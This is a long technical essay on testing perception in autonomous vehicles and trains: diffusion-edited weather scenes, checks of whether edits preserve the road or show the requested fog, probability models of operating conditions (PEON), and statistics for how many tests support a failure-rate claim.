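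Researchers compared three ways to edit a picture with diffusion models. In one, instruction editing, the model InstructPix2Pix receives the picture and a command such as "change season to autumn". One setting controls how closely the model follows the command, and another controls how much of the picture it preserves. Following the command too closely may change the shape of the road, while preserving too much of the picture may leave the season unchanged.

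In inpainting, the simulator marks the pixels that belong to the road. Stable Diffusion keeps those pixels unchanged and generates the rest of the image from a text description. The old road and the new surroundings may not match, so the third method adds a refinement step. It adds noise to the inpainted image and uses another model, ControlNet, to redraw the whole image, guided by the text and the edges in the original view.

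Baresi and colleagues began with 52 conditions, including weather, seasons, times of day and places. They left out rain and snow because a slippery road may require different steering, which would make the original label wrong. However, they kept "winter", which may also bring snow into the images. Zhang, Kantarci and Siddique (2025), in *A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, added snow to driving scenes and expected the output to stay within a margin of the original. This expectation is reasonable for a network that only has to find the lane, but less reasonable for one that has to steer.

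The nine conditions for the driving tests were chosen with the help of an autoencoder, like those used to validate generated digits, that measured how much the edited pictures differed from the driving systems' training data. Sunny, summer and afternoon scenes differed least. Autumn, desert and winter scenes differed more, and dust storms, forests and night scenes differed most.

Diffusion models are too slow for this kind of test, taking 0.9 to 2.2 seconds per picture. The scenery they generate can also change considerably from one frame to the next. The team therefore used distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate a large one. They trained 27 CycleGANs, one for each combination of condition and editing method, each on 2,000 pairs of original and edited pictures. A CycleGAN takes 12 milliseconds per picture and is more consistent from frame to frame. A test run with a CycleGAN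 took 16 minutes, compared with 15.7 minutes without editing and 53 to 77 minutes with the diffusion models.

### Did the road survive the edit?

A segmentation network finds the road in the original and edited pictures, and a program scores the similarity of the two road shapes from 0 to 1. The program discards the edited picture if the score is below 0.9. Baresi and colleagues chose this limit using 150 simulator images of straight roads, left turns and right turns. The limit had to separate pictures of different turns, even if that meant discarding some good ones.

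By this measure, 52% of the pictures from instruction editing were valid, compared with 88% from inpainting with refinement and 99% from inpainting. The last figure isn't surprising, because inpainting doesn't alter the road. "Valid" here means only that the correct steering should be unchanged (label preservation).

The team then showed people 108 pairs of pictures and asked whether the road had the same shape and direction in both. At least two-thirds of the participants agreed on 87 pairs:

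| | People: same road | People: different road |
|---|---|---|
| Program accepted | 48 | 3 |
| Program rejected | 16 | 20 |

Baresi and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 3%, or 3 of all 87 pairs. For a tester who uses only accepted pictures, the relevant rate is 3 of 51, or about 6%. With so few pairs, the true rate could be as high as 16%. The program also rejected a quarter of the pairs in which people saw the same road, but this only wastes time.

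People judged images from the diffusion models, but the driving tests used images from the distilled CycleGAN networks. A CycleGAN redraws the whole image, including the road that inpainting had protected, so the program has to check the images again during the drive.

### Six hundred failures

Baresi and colleagues tested four lane-keeping systems in nine conditions with three editing methods, for a total of 108 simulations. The cars left the lane 519 times and hit something 81 times. The table divides these 600 failures by method and by how familiar the conditions were.

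| Method | Pictures that passed the road check | Failures, familiar conditions | Failures, in between | Failures, unfamiliar conditions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction editing | 52% | 35 | 124 | 252 | 411 |
| Inpainting | 99% | 12 | 24 | 61 | 97 |
| Inpainting with refinement | 88% | 22 | 20 | 50 | 92 |

The simulator's own conditions, which include rain, snow, fog and different times of day, produced 31 failures. The edited scenes exposed almost 20 times as many over 27 runs per system, but the paper doesn't give the number of runs for the simulator's own conditions.

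It also doesn't count how many of the 600 failures the plain simulator had missed. Subtracting 31 from 600 wouldn't give that number, because nobody matched the failures one by one. But a minimum can be calculated from the published shares of the track where each system failed. One system, Epoch, failed in 4 of the track's 40 sectors under the simulator's own conditions and in 35 under unfamiliar conditions with instruction editing, so at least 31 sectors had failures that the simulator hadn't revealed. The same subtraction gives 28, 21 and 11 sectors for the other systems, so at least 91 failures occurred in sectors where the simulator had found none for that system. With inpainting alone, the minimum is 20.

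More than two-thirds of the failures came from instruction editing, the method whose pictures failed the road check most often. People in a separate survey also rated its pictures the least realistic. Baresi and colleagues acknowledge that unrealistic pictures may mislead the driving systems even when the road is intact. Some of these failures may therefore reflect flaws in the editing more than the effects of night or dust. Even so, retraining the systems on a mixture of old and edited pictures reduced failures in the simulator's own conditions by 35% on average.

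If inpainting turns a daytime view into night, it leaves the road's pixels unchanged, so the road still looks sunlit in a dark landscape. The autoencoder's errors are consistent with this. They rose from 0.074 in familiar conditions to 0.218 in unfamiliar ones for instruction editing, but only from 0.067 to 0.078 for inpainting. Inpainting had the best validity rate, but it may be the worst method for showing the chosen condition on the road, which is where it matters most to a lane-keeping system.

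The team also tried a more complex system, InterFuser, in the city traffic of the CARLA simulator. It has three cameras and a lidar, which measures distances with laser light. InterFuser ran 25 red lights and hit three vehicles with the edited views, but did neither with the original views. For this test, the program also compared the shapes of vehicles, pedestrians, signs and traffic lights. Comparing shapes can't detect a change of colour, so if a distilled network made a red light look yellow or green, the picture could pass the check and the error would be wrongly attributed to InterFuser. Someone should look at the 25 cases before counting them as faults.

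### Does the picture show the requested condition?

Neither survey asked people whether a picture showed the condition in the prompt. When prompted for fog, a generator may add none, or too little to notice, and the picture would still pass the road check. If the tester then files it under fog, a condition cell looks covered when it isn't. Zhang and colleagues' algorithm includes a check for ODD compliance, but they don't report how often the check is right.

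The vision-language models that Ünal and colleagues tested on photographs could do this job without special training. Their study of May 2026 gives each model's recall, the share of images in which it found the labelled condition, for groups of conditions rather than for fog or rain separately:

| Model | Weather | Scenery | Signs | Road markings | Trigger conditions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
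| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Molmo-72B | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.45 |

"Trigger conditions" are problems such as a sign that is hard to read. The weather column is based on 120 images, so the difference between 0.72 and 0.77 is six images. The wording of the prompt mattered more than the choice among the three best models. With a plain list of all 232 conditions, GPT-4o's recall was 0.40, and when the researchers asked it to re-examine its answers, recall fell to 0.36. Ünal and colleagues consider 0.73 too low for a system that monitors the ODD while driving, but useful for work in which people can catch the errors.

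The team measured false reports on the second dataset, where 82% of GPT-4o's reports were correct. Those reports concerned roads, signs and similar objects, not weather, so the tester has to measure false reports of fog on pictures from her own generator.

Suppose a checker for fog is right 90% of the time, both on pictures with fog and on pictures without it. A generator produces 1,000 pictures, and half of them actually show fog. The checker accepts 450 of the 500 foggy pictures and 50 of the 500 others, so 50 of the 500 pictures it accepts, or 10%, show no fog.

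That share depends heavily on the generator:

| Pictures that really show fog | Accepted, with fog | Accepted, without fog | Wrong among those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 of 1,000 | 810 | 10 | 1% |
| 500 of 1,000 | 450 | 50 | 10% |
| 100 of 1,000 | 90 | 90 | 50% |

A tester won't know in advance what share p of the pictures show fog, but can work it out from the share a that the checker accepts. If the checker accepts 90% of pictures with fog and 10% of those without, then a = 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p), so p = (a − 0.1) / 0.8. If it accepts 40% of the pictures, about 37.5% of all the pictures show fog, and nearly 16% of the accepted ones show no fog.

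Such errors make the pedestrian detector look better than it is. If it misses 40% of pedestrians in fog and 1% in clear weather, a "fog" set in which a tenth of the pictures are clear gives a miss rate of 0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 1% = 36.1%. The true bias may be larger. A checker probably recognises thick fog more easily than thin fog, or it may reject scenes so dense that little is visible, and either would change the mix of fog that remains. A second checker would reduce the wrong pictures from 10% to about 1% if its errors were independent of the first's, but two models trained on similar photographs may well make the same mistakes.

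### What else changed?

An edit can also change things the tester didn't mention. In *SEFAR* (August 2026), Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues compare pictures before and after an edit to find which change made a network fail. They start from a requirement, for example that a car must not accelerate when another vehicle is in its lane less than 10 metres ahead. The tester then lists features that shouldn't affect the decision, such as the other vehicle's colour, and arranges them in a tree from general to specific.

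A diffusion model edits one feature at a time, making ten versions of each of 100 pictures. If the network breaks the requirement, a vision-language model describes the differences between the edited picture and the original. An algorithm groups similar descriptions, and the next round concentrates on the features that appeared most often. The method found that teal vehicles caused failures, although nobody had put teal in the tree. When the vehicle ahead was green, the network failed in 39.7% of the tests, compared with 11.3% when it was blue and 10.5% when it was a truck.

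These failures count only if the condition in the requirement still holds after the edit. If the editing model removes the vehicle ahead, for example, accelerating is no longer a failure. Automatic checkers found that the condition still held in 93.4% of the pictures on average. For one requirement, about accelerating at a green light on a clear road, edits to the background kept the condition in 84.3% of the pictures, but the network passed only 36.3% of the tests. Even if the network failed on all of the 15.7% of pictures that the checker rejected, 48% of all the tests would still be failures with the condition intact.

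The checker could wrongly reject a picture or wrongly accept one. Mozumder and colleagues inspected some rejected pictures and concluded that the checker had been too strict, since the road and the objects around it hadn't changed. They also note that the green light was sometimes hard to see in the original picture. In those cases, an unchanged scene doesn't establish that the car should accelerate.

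The same comparison would help a tester who edits the weather in a scene. A list of differences might show that adding fog had also removed a parked car or added an unlabeled pedestrian.

### Which generated events count as evidence

*WM-Cov* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, August 2026) separates three kinds of coverage for tests in world models, which are generative simulators where the traffic reacts to the system under test. Requested coverage counts the conditions in the prompts, realised coverage counts those that actually appeared, and valid coverage counts those supported by events that are neither generator errors nor repetitions. In the paper's example, a tester requests a pedestrian crossing on a rainy night but gets a daytime scene with only vehicles, so the run doesn't count towards rain, night or pedestrians.

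Suppose the tester writes prompts for all eight of the pedestrian detector's condition cells. The generator never produces heavy traffic on a wet night, and in another cell every image is mislabelled. Requested coverage is then 8/8, realised coverage is 7/8, and valid coverage, the only one of the three that belongs in a safety argument, is 6/8.

Cui and colleagues classified 690 of 1,219 dangerous-looking events from a traffic simulation, or 57%, as artifacts, such as an emergency stop where the map had a gap. Only 230 were valid failures of the driving system. When they chose 100 events purely to cover as many kinds as possible, they got 17 valid failures and 58 artifacts. With their own selection rule, which penalises artifacts, they got 99 valid failures and no artifacts, but slightly lower coverage. The rule depends on knowing which events are artifacts, and a tester with a new generator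 would first have to find that out.

People may not agree on the categories either. In a sample of 141 events, two rounds of labelling matched exactly for only 41%, mostly because it was unclear when one failure counted as a repeat of another. The labels for artifacts were much more reliable.

Cui and colleagues also made 360 requests to DriveArena, a simulator that uses a generative model to draw the camera views. The prompts included fog at dawn with cyclists and rain at night. They classified a request as fully realised if the simulation ran to the end and the driving system responded, which happened for 304 requests (84%). They didn't test separately whether the pictures matched the prompts, so the 84% doesn't measure how often a request for fog produced fog.

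### How much fog is "fog"?

Even a picture that undoubtedly shows fog may show the wrong kind. Many programs add fog with a formula from atmospheric optics, which *A paired synthetic construction-site image dataset for robust computer vision* (2026) gives as

I_fog = I × e^(−βd) + A × (1 − e^(−βd))

where I is the original brightness of a pixel, d the distance to the object it shows, A the brightness of the fog itself and β the fog's density. Distant objects fade into the colour of the fog, and nearby ones stay clear. Visibility is commonly defined as the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains, which makes it about 3/β.

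The construction-site dataset calls fog "heavy" at a visibility of 300 to 500 metres. *Enhancing Visual Perception in Foggy Conditions via Multiclass Fog Density Modeling* (2026) calls it "light" at β = 0.03, which corresponds to only 100 metres if β is per metre, and "very heavy" at β = 0.12. *Context-aware Bayesian Fusion for Multimodal Object Detection* (2026) avoids such names and sets the visibility to 30, 50 or 75 metres. For a pedestrian 40 metres from the camera, the formula gives these results:

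| Fog | Contrast that remains at 40 m |
|---|---|
| "Heavy", construction sites (300–500 m visibility) | 67–79% |
| "Light", β = 0.03 | 30% |
| 75 m visibility | 20% |
| 30 m visibility | 2% |
| "Very heavy", β = 0.12 | 0.8% |

One project's heavy fog would barely affect the detector, while another's light fog removes more than two-thirds of the contrast. A text prompt containing the word "fog" could produce either, and a checker that only reports whether fog is present would accept both. The tester also can't easily compare the generated image with real fog, because real datasets usually don't record visibility, as *Context-aware Bayesian Fusion for Multimodal Object Detection* points out.

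With the formula, she at least knows the fog density in every picture and can cover the range that the ODD allows. But the simple version assumes that fog is equally dense everywhere. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) describes a method called FoHIS, which varies the density by place and by height above the ground but takes much more computation. The formula also requires the distance to every object. A simulator can supply this, but for a photograph another network usually has to estimate it.

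Fog also has effects that the formula doesn't model. Drivers turn on their headlights, and the light scatters into a glow. *AutoWeather4D* (2026) has to mention thick fog, headlights, dim streetlights and scattered daylight in its fog prompt. In real fog, the road may also be damp, traffic may be slower and fewer people may be out walking. A summer-afternoon image edited to show fog keeps its original traffic, so even a test set with the right share of foggy images doesn't accurately represent operation in fog.

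Fog and dust affect lidar as well as cameras. *Context-aware Bayesian Fusion for Multimodal Object Detection* adds fog to both the lidar data and the pictures. Baresi and colleagues left InterFuser's lidar data unchanged. The data still match the shape of the scene, but they don't match a dust storm, which would reduce a real lidar's range.

Removing fog is harder still, because the picture doesn't contain what the fog hid. *RealWeather* (2026) prompts the model to leave clear sky in the hidden areas and not to add buildings there. If a tower block stood behind the fog, the "clear" version would be wrong, however realistic it looked.

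Generators are also likely to be least reliable in the conditions where testers most need them. *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Song, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reviews 91 studies and lists poor performance on underrepresented data among the common problems. SeFaR's tests on Mars pictures included a dust storm. The network failed in 2.4% of those tests, but the dataset had no photographs of a Martian dust storm to check the generated images against.

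Edited pictures are better suited to comparing conditions. Suppose a tester takes 300 clear scenes with one pedestrian each and adds fog with a visibility of 50 metres. The detector finds 297 of the pedestrians in the clear versions and 210 in the foggy ones. The layout, clothing and traffic are the same in both versions, so they can't explain the difference. She can conclude that this simulated fog lowers the detection rate by 29 percentage points on these scenes. To estimate the drop on real foggy days, she would need to know how dense the fog usually is and who is on the street in those conditions.

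## Automatic train operation: test cases drawn according to their probability

If a tester knew how often fog, snow and people on the track occur together, she could draw test scenes in the proportions that a train will meet. Wiesbrock and Großmann (2024) propose a model for this, the probabilistically extended ontology (PEON), in *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems*, published in the proceedings of an IEEE conference on AI testing. Hans-Werner Wiesbrock works for ITPower Solutions, a testing company in Berlin, and Jürgen Großmann for the research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS. In September 2026, Wiesbrock worked out the method in much more detail for automatic train operation, in a technical report that was not peer-reviewed.

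When a conventional program fails a test, a programmer can usually find and correct the faulty line, but nobody can do this for a neural network that misses one person on the track. Any network will also go on making some errors. The useful result of a test is therefore a failure rate, which always refers to some population of situations. A claim that a system detects 99.9999% of people on the track must refer to people in the conditions in which the trains will run. Wiesbrock and Großmann conclude that test cases must be complete, so that every kind of situation in the ODD can occur among them, and representative in the proportional sense.

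### From a list of things to a probability for each scene

An ontology is a structured list of the things in a domain, their attributes and the relations among them. To turn one into a PEON, engineers and a program go through six steps:

1. The engineers list the things that matter and their attributes. In the railway example, a track has three to seven sections, each with a length, a curvature and a direction. Signals have a type, a state and a position. The list also includes stations, forests, crossing roads and the weather.
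2. They divide each attribute into classes, such as calm, weak, moderate and strong wind. Every combination of classes is a condition cell.
3. They give each attribute a marginal distribution, which is how often each class occurs regardless of everything else. Meteorological tables supply many of these.
4. They state the dependencies as short rules or functions. It doesn't snow in warm weather, temperature rises towards midday and then falls, and high-speed lines have longer and straighter sections than urban ones.
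5. The program computes a joint distribution that reproduces the marginals and follows the rules as closely as possible. It stores the result as a Bayesian network, in which the probabilities for each attribute depend only on attributes earlier in the order.
6. The program draws test cases from the network. It might draw a high-speed line first, then five track sections of the kind such lines usually have. Finally, it replaces each class with a number, so that a "fast" vehicle, between 50 and 150 km/h, gets a speed of 87 km/h.

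Steps 3 and 4 save a great deal of work. A full Bayesian network needs a table of conditional probabilities for every dependent attribute, and engineers would have to revise these tables whenever they subdivided a class. With a PEON, they change a few formulas and the program recalculates the tables.

The railway example is still crude. It includes a train and cars on two crossing roads but leaves pedestrians as an exercise, even though detecting people is its main example of a quality target. The cars don't slow down as they approach the railway, because the example has no dependencies between vehicles. Unless the engineers state a dependency between attributes, the program assumes that the attributes are related only through their common causes.

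### Season and snow

Suppose that winter makes up 25% of the year and that snow falls 5% of the time. These two marginals leave open how often snow falls in winter. Let s be the share of all time that is both winter and snowy. Snow outside winter then takes up 5% − s, winter without snow 25% − s, and the remaining time 70% + s. Any s from 0 to 5% fits, including the following values:

| Assumption | Snow in winter (s) | Snow outside winter | Winter snow scenes in 1,000 tests |
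|---|---|---|---|
| Season and snow are independent | 1.25% | 3.75% | 12 or 13 |
| A fifth of the snow falls outside winter | 4% | 1% | 40 |
| All the snow falls in winter | 5% | 0% | 50 |

A tester who uses only the marginal probabilities and treats the attributes as independent would draw three times as many snow scenes outside winter as in it. Determining the joint distribution of two attributes with n and m classes takes (n − 1)(m − 1) numbers beyond the marginals, which is 12 for five classes of temperature and four of precipitation.

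Mathematicians call a joint distribution with given marginals a coupling. To choose one, the program solves an optimal transport problem. The classic version concerns bakeries that each produce a fixed number of loaves and shops that each sell a fixed number, and asks for the cheapest way to deliver the bread. Here the two marginals take the place of the bakeries' output and the shops' sales, and the program minimises

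Σ c(i, j) p(i, j)

where p(i, j) is the probability of classes i and j together and c(i, j) is a cost for combinations that go against the rule. For season and snow, the cost is 1 for snow outside winter and for winter without snow, and 0 otherwise. The total is then (0.05 − s) + (0.25 − s) = 0.30 − 2s, which is smallest when s is as large as possible, at 5%. The program puts all the snow in winter.

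This rule is too strict for places where it snows in March or November, so the engineers can add noise. The program then gives each combination a weight of 1 if it fits the rule and e^(−β) if it doesn't, and rescales the rows and columns of the table until the marginals are correct again. With β = 0, season and snow are independent. As β grows, snow outside winter becomes rarer, and β ≈ 1.32 produces the middle row of the table.

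The marginals don't determine β, so engineers still have to supply it. They can estimate it from records that contain both season and snow, but those records would also give s directly. Without them, β is a guess. A mistake in the marginals can also go unnoticed, because the program returns a best fit even when no coupling can satisfy the rule against snow in warm weather. For example, if one table gives 5% for snow and another gives only 3% for cold weather, the best fit has snow in warm weather 2% of the time.

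### When a cell is small enough

Engineers could divide snow into light, moderate and heavy, then subdivide each class. Testers of conventional software stop subdividing when the uniformity hypothesis holds, meaning that a test's result doesn't depend on which value they pick from a class. For example, if a braking system has a speed class of 30 to 80 km/h, a test at 35 km/h should have the same outcome as one at 72 km/h.

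A network can fail on one image and succeed on a very similar one, so Wiesbrock and Großmann require only that the probability of failure be the same throughout each cell. Engineers should keep dividing the cells until they expect this to be true.

The hypothesis matters most in step 6, when the program picks a number from a class with every value equally likely. Suppose the class "fast" covers 50 to 150 km/h, and a detector misses 1% of obstacles below 100 km/h and 5% above. Uniform draws from the class give a miss rate of 3%. If 90% of the trains in that class run at more than 100 km/h, the true rate is 4.6%. A tester who drew speeds in their real proportions would get 4.6% on average, even though the miss rate varies within the class.

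She can check the hypothesis by splitting a cell and comparing the two halves, but she needs about 280 tests in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 1% and 5% at the usual 5% significance level. With thousands of cells, she can check only a few. The method's developers concede that engineers can hardly carry out the refinement systematically, and advise them to model as finely as possible.

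### How many tests are enough

The 299 tests that a 1% limit requires in a single condition cell are also enough for a whole domain, if the tests follow its frequencies. A system that fails with probability p passes n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and at a failure rate of exactly 1% this should be at most 5%:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.07

299 tests without a failure support a failure rate below 1% at 95% confidence. For a small failure rate p, the number of tests needed is about 3/p. Supporting a claim of 99.9999% detection, where p is one in a million, takes about three million tests with a person on the track and no misses.

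The rule is hard on good systems. A detector with a failure rate of 0.5%, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of passing 299 tests in a row. If the plan allows some failures, it needs more tests but rejects fewer good systems:

| Failures allowed | Tests needed for a 1% limit | Chance that a detector with a 0.5% failure rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% |
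| 12 | about 1,940 | about 82% |

The tester has to choose a row before she starts. If she began a new set of 299 after every failed attempt, a detector with a failure rate of exactly 1% would have a more than 50% chance of passing within 14 attempts.

Wiesbrock and Großmann give a different example for a single cell. A developer claims a failure rate of 5%, give or take half a percentage point, and the tester accepts a 20% risk of error in either direction. They calculate that the tester needs at least 9,326 tests with at most 513 failures. These settings are lenient for a safety case. The limit of 513 is 5.5% of the tests, so a system with a true failure rate of 5.5% would pass about half the time.

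Running so many tests in every cell would be impractical, so they recommend dividing the tests among the cells according to each cell's frequency and the variability of its results. Their printed formula omits the square root in Neyman's rule. For the pedestrian detector with 1,000 images, it gives 572 clear, 274 rain and 154 fog instead of 785, 172 and 43. The estimate is still valid, but its standard error rises from 0.36 to 0.39 percentage points.

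### What the 299 tests assume

The calculation holds only if the test cases are drawn independently from the operating conditions, the system doesn't change during the tests, and the tester recognises every failure. A camera that takes ten images a second records 299 images in about half a minute, but they all show the same approach to the same signal, so they are closer to one independent test than to 299.

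Salako and Muhammad (2026) say in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that independence is at best an approximation for a system that makes one decision after another. They also assume a stable mix of conditions and limit each assessment to one kind of operation, such as one software version driving on dry city streets by day at 10 to 15 metres a second.

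Salako and Muhammad are mainly concerned about records that count failures without distinguishing between types. In their example, a safety monitor in a car makes 50,000 decisions, with two false alarms and two missed dangers. A log that gives only the total of four failures could equally describe four missed dangers. They find that conclusions from such logs can be dangerously optimistic even when the assessor tries to be cautious. On a railway, a false alarm stops the train but a missed person may be killed, so a tester should likewise count the two separately.

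### Old results and training data

A company may already have thousands of test results from images chosen for other reasons. With a PEON, a tester can assign each image to a cell and reweight the results by the model's frequencies. If the old labels are coarser than the model, the tester can merge cells, for example by adding up the frequencies of light, moderate and heavy snow.

If every old snow image shows light snow, reweighting the images cannot correct the result. A cell without old images needs new tests. The confidence limits also have to be recalculated, because a few heavily weighted images may dominate the result.

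The same comparison works for training data. An engineer labels a random sample of the training images and uses a standard test, such as χ², to compare it with the model. If the model predicts 50 snow scenes in a sample of 1,000 images and the sample contains 12, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Either the training data has too few snow scenes or the model overestimates how often they occur.

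The developers also describe how to estimate a PEON from labelled data. This saves work, but if the engineers estimate it from the training data, the comparison can't reveal a bias in that data. They need an independent source for at least some of the frequencies.

### The experiments against combinatorial selection

Wiesbrock and Großmann reject combinatorial selection, such as pairwise testing, as a basis for statistics. They tested a network that detects objects in photographs from COCO, a large public collection, and described the images by whether and how they show people, vehicles, outdoor objects and accessories. They compared random samples with samples that covered all combinations of two, three or four attributes. The combinatorial samples gave different quality figures from the random ones, and the more attributes they combined, the less they resembled the collection. Wiesbrock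 and Großmann conclude that such selection will never reproduce the figures the developer reports.

Another experiment used PETA, a collection of pedestrian pictures labelled with attributes such as age and clothing. The developer's accuracy was about 0.955. Sampling evenly across the attributes gave a clearly different accuracy. Samples that followed the attributes' marginal frequencies came closer to the developer's figure, whether the frequencies were taken from PETA or roughly estimated from web statistics and the researchers' experience. Samples that also followed estimated dependencies between attributes came closer still.

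However, the researchers drew all the PETA test sets from the data on which the network had been trained. A test set that resembles that data should reproduce the network's accuracy on it, so the experiment shows that the method can match the developer's figure, but not that the figure is right for a new street or railway. *On a Systematic Test of ML-Based Systems* (Grube, Massah and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiments in more detail and concludes more modestly that the statistical make-up of the test data strongly influences the results.

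The objection also applies only when combinatorial tests are used to estimate a failure rate in operation, which a pairwise set can't supply unless the tester reweights its results. Gladisch and colleagues used pairwise sets to find missing combinations, and the experiments with COCO and PETA don't measure how well such sets do that.

### How rarely the dangerous cases come up

Suppose a person is on the track in 0.1% of scenes, snow falls in 5%, it is night in 40%, and, for simplicity, these are independent. A person on the track in snow at night then appears in 0.05 × 0.4 × 0.001 = 0.002% of scenes, or one in 50,000. A set of 299 random scenes has a 0.6% chance of including one, so the system could miss every such person and still pass.

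In *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* (Safety-Critical Systems Club, 2024), Sahu and Carlan also start from the difficulty of extrapolating from a test set to a whole operating domain. They say this is difficult because the set may be biased or unbalanced, may not represent the inputs in operation, and may contain too few of the scenarios in which an error endangers people. They consider it infeasible to build a test set large enough to solve these problems, so they recommend looking for defects instead.

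Sahu and Carlan's procedure starts with a measure of data quality, such as coverage of combinations of conditions. If the test set falls short, the tester adds images that fill the gap, checks whether the system does worse on them, and repeats the process with another measure. They tried this on a network that recognises stop signs and another that finds railway tracks in RailSem19 images. Both networks scored worse on the enlarged test sets, which they take as evidence that the new images uncovered weaknesses.

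As with DESIGNATE's search for failures, the lower score doesn't measure how often the system would fail in operation. Sahu and Carlan also take probability into account. Their coverage measure may lead to combinations such as a sunny scene with snow and a rainbow, and they want testers to filter these by how likely they are to occur. For the inputs that remain untested, they recommend a monitor that restricts the network's output when an image looks unfamiliar.

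To test a rare condition, such as "person on the track", a tester can fix it in the probability model and draw everything else from the conditional distribution. With 299 such scenes, she can test whether the miss rate is below 1%. If she also fixes snow and night, she needs another 299 scenes for that combination.

For ethical reasons, the method requires the permitted miss rate to hold for each group of people, not just on average. In the example given, the limit is one miss in 100 million cases. A system misses people with light skin once in ten billion cases and people with dark skin twice in 100 million. If the two groups are equally common, the average is close to the limit, but the rate for people with dark skin is twice the limit. Someone has to choose the groups, as with any table of condition cells, and showing that the system meets the limit would take about 300 million cases per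 group without a miss. The same reasoning applies to people in snow at night, so the rejection of coverage seems overstated.

A tester can also draw rare cases more often and reduce their weight afterwards, a technique called importance sampling. Salako and Muhammad note that it usually needs a validated model of the conditions, which a PEON is meant to provide. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) compares tests of selected driving scenarios with tests that simply accumulate miles, and finds that neither is always better.

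### Where the frequencies come from

The developers suggest weather services, statistical offices, railway institutes and reputable websites as sources for the marginal distributions. If no data exist, engineers can assume a common distribution, such as the normal distribution. Many figures in the railway example are illustrative, including the shares of urban lines (10%) and freight lines (40%). Several attributes have uniform distributions for simplicity.

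The frequency of common conditions is the easiest to estimate. A weather service can report how often it snows, but few records show how often someone stands on a track behind a bend. If engineers underestimate that frequency by a factor of ten, they will underestimate the expected number of accidents in that situation by the same factor.

The developers describe a PEON as a model of the ODD, but its frequencies describe the TOD, which differs between railway lines. For example, average German weather would not represent a coastal line or a mountain line.

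How often it snows can decide whether the system passes. Suppose the system fails in 0.5% of scenes without snow and 8% of scenes with snow. If snow falls 5% of the time, the overall failure rate is 0.95 × 0.5% + 0.05 × 8% = 0.875%, which is below a limit of 1%. If snow falls 10% of the time, the rate is 1.25%, which is above the limit. A tester who has kept separate results for snow can recalculate the rate for another line or after a change in climate. If she has only recorded 299 passes on the old mix of scenes, she has to test again.

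### From a sampled description to an image

The program outputs a description of a scene, such as a regional line in light snow with a signal on the left and a car at 87 km/h. Someone still has to turn it into an image with the right snow, light and surfaces. The developers leave this step to each application.

Wiesbrock, Großmann and their partners drew test cases by probability in KI-LOK, a German research project on certifying object recognition for trains. Their pipeline draws test cases from a simple PEON, fills in numerical values, renders the scenes in a 3D simulation and passes the images to the network. The detailed 2026 method still has no reported failure rates for a train's detection system, and its developers say the next step is to try it thoroughly on a concrete AI system.

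In *Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes*, Schäfer and Cichon (2025) also describe the step from a list of conditions to concrete test cases as unstructured. They divide the ODD into small sections and represent obstacles as plain cubes of different sizes. A run succeeds if the vehicle stops safely and fails if it crashes. A tester can vary a cube's size systematically without modelling a person's clothes or posture, but because cubes lack these details, they can't be used to test whether a network recognises people.

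A renderer can also change the proportions set by the model. Suppose 50 of 1,000 descriptions include snow, but the renderer draws visible snow for only 30 of them. Snow then appears in 3% of the images instead of the intended 5%. With the failure rates above, the expected overall failure rate falls from 0.875% to 0.725%, so the system looks better than it is. The tester therefore has to check the frequencies in both the descriptions and the finished images against the model.

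## A driving test suite: measuring its distance from expected operation

A tester can use a single number to measure how much the frequencies in a finished test set differ from those expected in operation. In a method published in November 2025, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues treat a test suite as a list of proportions, one for each condition cell, and calculate its distance from the corresponding list for the TOD. A small distance means that the suite is representative in the proportional sense of ISO/PAS 8800.

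The distance is calculated using only cells inside the ODD. For the pedestrian detector, a tester would discard all motorway and high-speed cells and rescale both lists so that each adds up to 100%. The resulting distance doesn't show how much of the TOD she discarded, so she should report that share separately.

### Total variation distance

The main measure is the total variation distance

D = ½ Σ |πₖ − θₖ|

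where πₖ is the share of the suite in cell k and θₖ is the share of operation in that cell. D is also the largest difference between the probabilities that the two lists give to any group of cells. It is 0 if the lists are identical and 1 if they have no cell in common.

Suppose again that the detector spends 90% of its time in clear daylight, 9% in rain and 1% in fog at night. A set with equal thirds has a distance of ½ (0.567 + 0.243 + 0.323) = 0.57. Other sets of 1,000 images compare as follows:

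| Clear, rain and fog images | Distance |
|---|---|
| 900, 90, 10 | 0 |
| 910, 90, 0 | 0.01 |
| 1,000, 0, 0 | 0.10 |
| 785, 172, 43 (Neyman's split) | 0.115 |

Leaving out fog altogether increases the distance by only 0.01, although fog causes almost a quarter of the detector's misses in the earlier example. A set of only clear daylight images is even closer to expected operation than Neyman's split, which gives the most precise estimate of the overall miss rate. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues also use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each list with the average of the two and therefore stays finite when a cell is empty. It isn't much more sensitive here. The set without fog has a divergence of about 0.0035, on a scale that runs to 0.69.

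The check for missing conditions therefore has to come before the distance measurement. The University of Warwick's *Driving AI with the first quantifiable safety framework* (2025) describes OASISS, a procedure that follows this order and that Warwick researchers developed with the self-driving company Wayve. Its completeness check also covers conditions outside the ODD. For example, if a car that isn't designed for snow will drive in London, where it occasionally snows, the datasets should still include snow.

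### From operating records to an interval

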